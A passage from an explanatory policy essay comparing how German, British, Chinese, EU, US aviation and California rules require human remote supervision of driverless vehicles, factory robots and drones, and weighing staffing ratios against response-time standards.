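Congress could also weaken California's rules. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House in February 2026, contained a clause overriding state and local laws on autonomous vehicles, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246* (2026). If the bill passed with that clause, California's standards for remote staff might no longer apply, though the committee called it speculative whether the bill would pass or keep the clause.

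### Germany, Britain and China

Germany has regulated driverless vehicles on public roads since July 2021. Its Road Traffic Act requires "technical supervision", which it defines as a natural person who can switch off a vehicle's autonomous driving function and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously, because most duties begin when the vehicle sends a signal.

Suppose a lorry is unloading in the only lane, and a driverless shuttle could pass it only by crossing a solid line. The shuttle stops, proposes crossing the line and sends the supervisor enough data to judge the manoeuvre. The supervisor can then approve it or leave the shuttle where it is. The shuttle must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor gives it, and make a safe stop instead if the manoeuvre would endanger someone.

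That legally required check resembles the ability companies say their cars have to refuse bad advice, and it has the same weakness. A German shuttle given the same false answer as the Waymo car in Austin might also determine that passing the school bus was safe.

German law requires a vehicle's supervisor to contact the passengers immediately after a safe stop. Immediate contact would have helped in Wuhan, where at least one passenger waited about half an hour for an automated message.

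Germany's 2022 ordinance on autonomous vehicles requires supervisors to have a degree or technician's qualification in a subject such as mechanical or electrical engineering, as well as training and a driving licence. A qualified engineer may be better at working out why a vehicle has stopped, but an engineering qualification does not show that someone can quickly read a traffic scene through a camera, which is most of a Waymo agent's work. The requirement also makes supervisors expensive, which may lead companies to assign each one more vehicles, and German law does not limit the number.

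Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems when a vehicle makes a journey with nobody in charge on board. The operator is an organisation rather than an individual, which makes it harder to put all the blame on one badly paid agent. The Act leaves most of the detail to regulations, so it does not yet specify how many staff an operator needs or how to train them. The government has planned to start the full system in the second half of 2027, with a separate permit scheme for earlier passenger trials.

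China's transport ministry is the exception in setting a ratio of supervisors to vehicles. Its guidance of December 2023, issued for trial use, lets fully automated taxis use remote safety officers in designated areas if the city government agrees, with at least one officer for every three vehicles. The officers need the professional qualification for their kind of transport and training in emergencies. The guidance is not a statute, and Chinese cities also have their own rules for trials, so some robotaxi services may not follow the three-vehicle limit.

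### Robots that are machines, not vehicles

From 20 January 2027, a driverless cart in a European factory will come under EU Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery. The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which all its essential safety functions work without permanent interaction with an operator. The office team's cup-clearing robot would probably qualify if the team sold it in Europe.

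Where relevant, such a machine must have a *supervisory function*, a remote link that sends information and alerts to a supervisor. The supervisor can use this link to stop or restart the machine, or move it to a safe position. The function must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the area around the machine, directly or through cameras, and the machine's protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to run unless the supervisory function is active.

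This rule makes sense for restarting a cart that has stopped beside a fallen pallet, because somebody might be kneeling behind the pallet. It also limits how fast one person can deal with many machines, since each restart requires a look at the scene. But an active supervisory function does not prove that anyone is paying attention. A company could connect 200 carts to one supervisor who is away, and the function would still be active on all of them. The regulation mostly governs how manufacturers build the machine, while other workplace-safety laws govern how an employer staffs it.

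The EU AI Act puts more emphasis on the supervisor. Article 14 requires designers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output, and stop it safely. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

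Awareness of over-reliance probably won't do much to prevent it by itself, since even experts become complacent. An employer could meet part of the duty with a training slide on the subject and still have an operator watch uneventful screens for eight hours.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They also agreed to leave machinery mainly to the machinery rules, and the Act already leaves cars and aircraft to their own safety laws. Article 14 may therefore have little direct effect on the robots people usually picture when they read it.

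### Drones beyond the operator's sight

Part 107, the current American rules for small commercial drones, limits each pilot to one aircraft at a time unless the company has a waiver. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that most commercial drones also need an individual waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight.

In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, a rule that would make drone flights beyond the pilot's sight routine and move responsibility from the pilot to the company. Each company would name an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety and for checking that staff had enough training, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025). A flight coordinator would monitor flights as they happened and step in when necessary. One coordinator could oversee several aircraft, according to the drone-software company AirData.

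Under the proposal, a flight would need a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions required one, according to SkyTrade, a company that writes guides to drone law. The manufacturer knows the aircraft best, but it also has a reason to require as few coordinators as possible, because a drone that needs fewer is cheaper to run and easier to sell.

The FAA would partly check that incentive. It would judge proposals to fly multiple drones case by case, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. Case-by-case review suits a field in which one person might watch three drones inspecting a power line or 30 delivering parcels. But it makes the outcome hard to predict, and outsiders may not learn why one company got a higher limit than another.

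The FAA sent the final rule for White House review on 10 July 2026, and its text was not yet public then (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The final rule may differ from the proposal on any of these points.

### Counting people or timing answers

California considered a ratio as strict as China's. In April 2026, a state bill, SB 1246, required at least one remote assistant or driver for every three robotaxis. By June the bill required one for every five, and the Assembly's transportation committee recommended removing the ratio. The July version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026), instead required staff to respond immediately to all calls and incidents.

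If the first version had applied to Waymo's whole fleet of 3,000 cars, the company would have needed 1,000 people on duty. The second version would have required 600, but it had about 70. In the earlier example with invented rates, an average of 49 agents were busy at any moment, so 600 agents would have spent 92% of their time waiting. The blackout in that example needed 174 agents to keep the queue from growing, so 600 would have been more than enough. A ratio can therefore provide enough staff for emergencies, but the company has to pay most of them to wait on every other day.

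The main evidence for a low ratio comes from a study by Bogg and Birrell, which the transportation committee describes. People supervising automated vehicles did best with five and could handle up to nine for a while before their performance fell significantly. With only three, they tended to micromanage, mistake normal driving for a problem and take control unnecessarily. If that finding holds outside the experiment, China's limit and California's first proposal both risk giving people too little to do.

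But Bogg and Birrell studied people who watch vehicles continuously, not people who answer requests. Their result is a good reason not to ask one person to watch 43 cars, though it is weak evidence about whether one person can handle requests from 43 cars that each send one an hour.

A ratio also stays the same however often a robot needs help. If each answer takes a minute, a car that needs an answer after every ten minutes of driving has a fan-out of 11, while a car that needs one after every ten hours has a fan-out of 601. The company with the better car would save nothing on staff, so it would have less reason to improve its software. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* also objected that the bill imposed the same requirements on remote drivers and assistants, whose jobs are very different. That objection is right,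 because one person can advise many cars in turn but cannot safely steer three at once.

Still, an inspector can count the people at their desks and the cars on the road without relying on the company's account of how well it answers. But the transportation committee noted that nobody outside Waymo knows how many of its 3,000 cars are operating at a given time. A rule would also have to specify whether a parked car counts.

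The enacted law instead requires remote staff, from July 2028, to be able to respond "immediately" whenever someone or something requests their support. A company is excused if a wider telecommunications failure outside its control cuts off the car, but not if all its cars request support at once. What happened during the December 2025 blackout would therefore look like a violation if the mobile network was working. The company must also secure enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions it plans for.

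The law does not define "immediately" in seconds, and it will be hard to enforce. Cities can sue over late technicians and long obstructions, but the penalties do not cover the separate duty to answer the cars. The state relies mainly on its power over permits to enforce that duty. Companies will have to report how fast technicians arrive and how they respond to emergencies, but not how long a car waits for an assistant. An earlier version, with a ratio of one to five, would have required companies to keep records of remote staffing and send the state monthly counts of incidents in which remote staff took control, and the state would have published those counts. Legislators removed these requirements along with the ratio.

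A good response-time rule would need a numerical target and a short measurement period. Suppose the law required companies to answer 99.9% of requests within 30 seconds, measured over a year. In the invented example, 3,000 cars make about 26 million requests a year. During a five-hour blackout, the 70 agents answer about 21,000 requests, nearly all of them late. That is 0.08% of the year's total, so the company would meet its target even though the average wait that evening was 14 minutes. If the rule applied to each hour separately, the company would miss the target in all five hours of the blackout.

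A time limit would also encourage agents to guess. The agent in Austin could have answered within any limit and still told the car to pass the school bus. Regulators would therefore need to check a random sample of answers against the recordings, much as a company can check tasks that raised no alarm.

Such a rule would require little new equipment. Waymo already assesses its agents on how quickly and accurately they handle requests, so it must collect much of the data the rule would need.
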